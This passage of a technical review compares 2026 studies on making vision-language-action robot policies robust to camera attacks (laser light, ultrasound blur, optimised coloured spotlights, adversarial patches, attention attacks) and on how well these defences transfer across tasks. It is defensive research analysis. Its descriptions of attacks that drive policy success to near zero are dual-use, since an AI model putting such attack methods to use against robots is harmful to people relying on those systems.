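VLAs have far more weights and start from broad pretraining. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained four VLAs against simulated camera attacks, including laser light, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound that confuses image stabilisation. After training on clean data, they continued training on data that was 30% attacked, choosing the type and strength of each attack at random.

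They report that this preserves performance, with an average decline of about 3% on clean LIBERO tasks. Their published figures for four policies on four suites give a smaller average decline of 1.4 points, but π0's success rate on the long tasks fell from 85.2% to 77.4%. On those tasks, its average success rate under the six attacks at medium strength rose only from 73.9% to 78.7%. At face value, training π0 this way raises its overall success rate on long tasks only if attacks affect more than 62% of episodes. Some of the decline on clean images may be chance, since the trained π0 did better with blurred images (82.6%) than with clean ones. OpenVLA gained much more and lost less. Its success rate on the object suite rose from 0% to 66.6% under medium ultrasound blur and fell by 3.0 points on clean images.

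Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, argue that mixing clean and perturbed data causes part of the drop in clean success, because the network must use fine detail in clean images but ignore detail that may be corrupt in perturbed ones. They therefore train in two stages. The first uses perturbed instructions and then perturbed images, with gradually increasing severity, and the second uses only clean data. Clean success rose by 2.75 points for π0, to 92.5%, and fell by 1.0 point for OpenVLA and 0.75 for OpenVLA-OFT.

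The evidence for a conflict is mixed. Xie and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the clean and perturbed losses. A value of 1 means that the gradients point in the same direction, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative value means that lowering one loss raises the other. In the original OpenVLA, the similarity was 0.09 for perturbed instructions and 0.51 for perturbed images, so for images the two gradients were more aligned than opposed.

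The comparison of training methods on OpenVLA also gives little support to separating the stages. "Seen" perturbations are of types used in training (success rates in per cent):

| Training | Images, seen | Images, unseen | Instructions, seen | Instructions, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robust training | 47.0 | 68.6 | 47.1 | 44.9 |
| Clean and perturbed data mixed | 51.1 | 67.4 | 65.6 | 52.7 |
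| Two stages, severity not controlled | 46.1 | 64.4 | 62.6 | 51.9 |
| Two stages, severity increasing | 51.3 | 68.6 | 68.1 | 55.8 |

Without the gradual increase in severity, the two-stage version did worse in every column than mixing the data, so the schedule seems to matter at least as much as the separation. For seen image perturbations, even the full method beat mixing by only about 0.1 points.

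On a real robot arm, OpenVLA-OFT trained in two stages succeeded in 42 of 60 trials with perturbed images, compared with 29 before. Without perturbation, it succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 18 before. That difference is too small to show that the training reduced success on unperturbed images, but a real reduction could easily go undetected in 20 trials.

### Why the verdicts differ

This is partly because the newer studies set an easier problem. The gesture network had to resist pixel changes chosen against its current weights, whereas Lu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues draw perturbations from a fixed list without searching for the worst one. A network can learn to recognise a cup through laser stripes and still be sensitive to other small pixel changes.

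This can't be the whole explanation, because Guo and colleagues do search for worst-case pixels, with a radius four times the one that ruined the gesture classifier, and their policy's clean success barely changed. Evidently a big pretrained model can train with a large radius and lose little clean success, which agrees with the 2022 results for the largest transformer. Their search takes only three steps, though, so the perturbations may be weaker than the radius suggests.

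The tasks also differ in how much an error matters. One misread gesture switches the follower robot on or off. A VLA that makes one poor movement receives a new image within a second and can often correct itself, so a small loss of accuracy per image may not lower its success rate. Even for the gesture robot, validation accuracy fell from 98.4% to 92.8% without causing additional errors in the seven scenarios.

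### A policy that ignores colour

A policy can also lose an ability that the benchmark doesn't test. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, attacked SmolVLA, a small VLA, with a coloured spotlight whose settings they optimised to cause failure. On LIBERO's object suite, its success rate fell from 89.4% to 0%. A second version, trained with random changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, completed 93.2% of episodes under the spotlight and 89.8% in normal light, so the added protection didn't reduce benchmark performance.

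Watanabe and colleagues then removed the colour from the test images. The original policy's success rate fell to 10.0%, while the second version still completed 90.5% of episodes. The second version had learned to ignore colour, which is seldom needed to complete LIBERO tasks.

A test on a real arm used a red and a blue ball of the same shape, and the instruction named one of them. In normal light, the original SmolVLA succeeded in 78.8% of trials and the version trained on random colours in 48.8%. In its 80 trials, the version trained on random colours succeeded 39 times and grasped the wrong ball 37 times, about the split expected from choosing a ball at random.

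The training allowed hue to shift by up to 180 degrees, which can make a red ball look blue while the instruction still contains the word "red" and the demonstrated action leads to that ball. The label is then wrong for the image, which violates the assumption in Lechner and colleagues' theorem that inputs in a set share the same label. Watanabe and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping hue constant and varying everything else. SmolVLA then succeeded in 95.0% of trials in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight.

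For π0.5, a successor to π0, random colours lowered the success rate from 47.5% to 40.0%, a difference that could be due to chance with 80 trials. But the original π0.5 was already close to guessing, and 35 of its 42 failures involved the wrong ball, so random colours could not have made it much worse at telling colours apart.

Watanabe and colleagues write their objective as a worst-case search but sample at random instead to save computation. The damage therefore came from the range of permitted changes, and searching that range for the worst colours would probably have been at least as harmful.

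### Transfer to other disturbances

Training on a fixed list of disturbances is more useful if it also protects against disturbances not on the list. Lu and colleagues describe their attacks as out-of-distribution, but they train and test on the same six kinds, so their results don't show whether the protection transfers to other kinds.

Xie and colleagues held some perturbation types out of training to test transfer. Their method improved π0 by an average of 16.49 points on the types used in training and 5.58 points on the unseen types, with instruction and image perturbations combined. For images alone, the published results give gains of 6.3 and 0.6 points, and almost half of the 6.3-point gain comes from shifted images.

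The 0.6-point difference is weak evidence about transfer, because the unseen images didn't lower the original π0's success rate. It completed 91.4% of episodes with these images, which contained time-varying versions of noise types from the training list, slightly more than with clean images. For instructions, the gain on unseen types was about 10 points. When the instruction included descriptions of irrelevant objects, the success rate rose from 3.0% to 23.3%, so some protection transferred, but the policy still failed in most episodes.

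Protection can also fail when a familiar type of noise is stronger. OpenVLA with two-stage training completed 65.0% of episodes under the Gaussian image noise in Xie and colleagues' main tests. It completed 1.0% under the stronger noise used to compare it with Guo and colleagues' method, which completed 60.9%. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the stronger noise in Guo and colleagues' training.

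Flow-matching policies can also appear robust because of how researchers formulate the attack. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) describes DRIFT as an attack designed to derail the whole trajectory instead of maximising the error of a single output.

### Transfer to other tasks

Protection against the same attack transfers much better from one task to another. The clearest evidence builds on a defence from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025). The paper's attack places a patch in the camera's view to disrupt the output of the visual encoder, the part of a VLA that converts images into input for the language model. Its defence trains the encoder on patched images to match the original encoder's output for the clean versions. A second loss term trains it to keep its output for clean images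 unchanged.

In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Jinquan Zhang, Run Yang and colleagues (2026) subtract the encoder's weights before this training from its weights afterwards, then add the difference, Δ, to the encoder of a policy for different tasks, with no further training. To combine two updates, they average them and rescale the result to the mean length of the originals. The rescaling is necessary because the two updates are nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.09), so their average has a length of about 7.8, compared with about 10.6 before averaging.

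They took updates from LIBERO's spatial and object suites and added them to OpenVLA-OFT policies for the goal and long suites. The table gives success rates in per cent, with patches in both camera views for the attacked results:

| Defence | Goal, clean | Goal, attacked | Long, clean | Long, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 | 22.2 | 93.2 | 10.0 |
| Update from the spatial suite | 93.0 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
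| Average of two updates | 94.6 | 76.6 | 90.4 | 62.0 |
| Average, rescaled | 97.2 | 95.4 | 92.4 | 79.4 |
| Defence trained on the target suite | 96.4 | 96.2 | 92.6 | 85.2 |

Adding the two updates makes the combined update twice as long as averaging them would, which lowered attacked success to 74.2% and 54.4%, and clean success to 86.4% and 76.8%.

They also tested π0 on a real arm with printed patches, using four tasks and 100 trials per task in each condition. The patches lowered average success from 68.0% to 20.3%. Rescaled updates from two other tasks raised it to 45.8%, close to the 48.5% from a defence trained on the target task. They don't report how the defended policies performed on the real arm without a patch, so it is unknown whether the defences lower success there.

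In simulation, adversarial training lowered π0's clean success on the long suite from 81.0% to 75.8%. The method also requires policies with the same encoder architecture and initial weights.

Protection was weaker when Jinquan Zhang and colleagues optimised new patches against the defended policies. With the rescaled update, the success rate under attack fell from 95.4% to 81.2% on the goal suite and from 79.4% to 46.6% on the long suite. With the defence trained on the long suite itself, it fell further, from 85.2% to 43.8%.

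A different attack, aimed at the model's attention, defeated the transferred defence almost completely. For OpenVLA on the goal suite, the rescaled update gave 59.2% success against the original patches but only 2.0% against the attention attack. Updates from a source defence that resists both attacks gave 72.4% against the original patches and 71.8% against the attention attack. The transferred update therefore protects only against attacks that the source defence covers. This is plausible because the tasks share a robot, cameras and an encoder, and the patch attacks the encoder regardless of the task.

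### Which lessons apply to action noise

The colour result suggests that training on perturbed actions may make policies less precise in a way that LIBERO doesn't test. Guo and colleagues' clean success rate doesn't rule this out, because many LIBERO tasks may tolerate errors of 0.03. A test would need to run the policy without disturbance on tasks with a tolerance smaller than the radius, such as inserting a peg into a tight hole.

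Pretraining probably also affects how much clean success a policy loses in adversarial training on action noise. The driving networks suggest that a small policy trained from scratch might lose more than π0 did. Pretraining may help to a different degree with actions than with images, though, because the language model behind a VLA has seen huge numbers of images but no motor commands.

Robustness to one type of disturbance also seems likely to transfer poorly to others, and Guo and colleagues' model with only the action term got worse at handling rotated images. Robustness seems to transfer to stronger noise better for actions than for images, judging by how their OpenVLA version improved under constant bias, although that model also trained on perturbed images and instructions.

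Xie and colleagues' explanation of the conflict does not apply to action noise, because it assumes that the label stays fixed, and action noise changes the label too. Ending training with a clean stage would still be an easy experiment, and it would show whether the protection lasts once the labels stop changing.

The drop under re-optimised patches matters only if someone tampers with the commands, since ordinary wear doesn't adapt to the policy.

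Adding a defended camera encoder can't directly transfer the effect of the action term, because perturbed actions never pass through the encoder. Jinquan Zhang and colleagues left the action parts of their policies unchanged. For π0, the equivalent would be to take the difference between two action experts' weights and add it to the action expert of another policy, where all the policies control the same robot with the same command format. Testing this would take two training runs with the action term on one LIBERO suite, one with perturbed actions and one without, and a test of the weight difference on another suite under motor bias.
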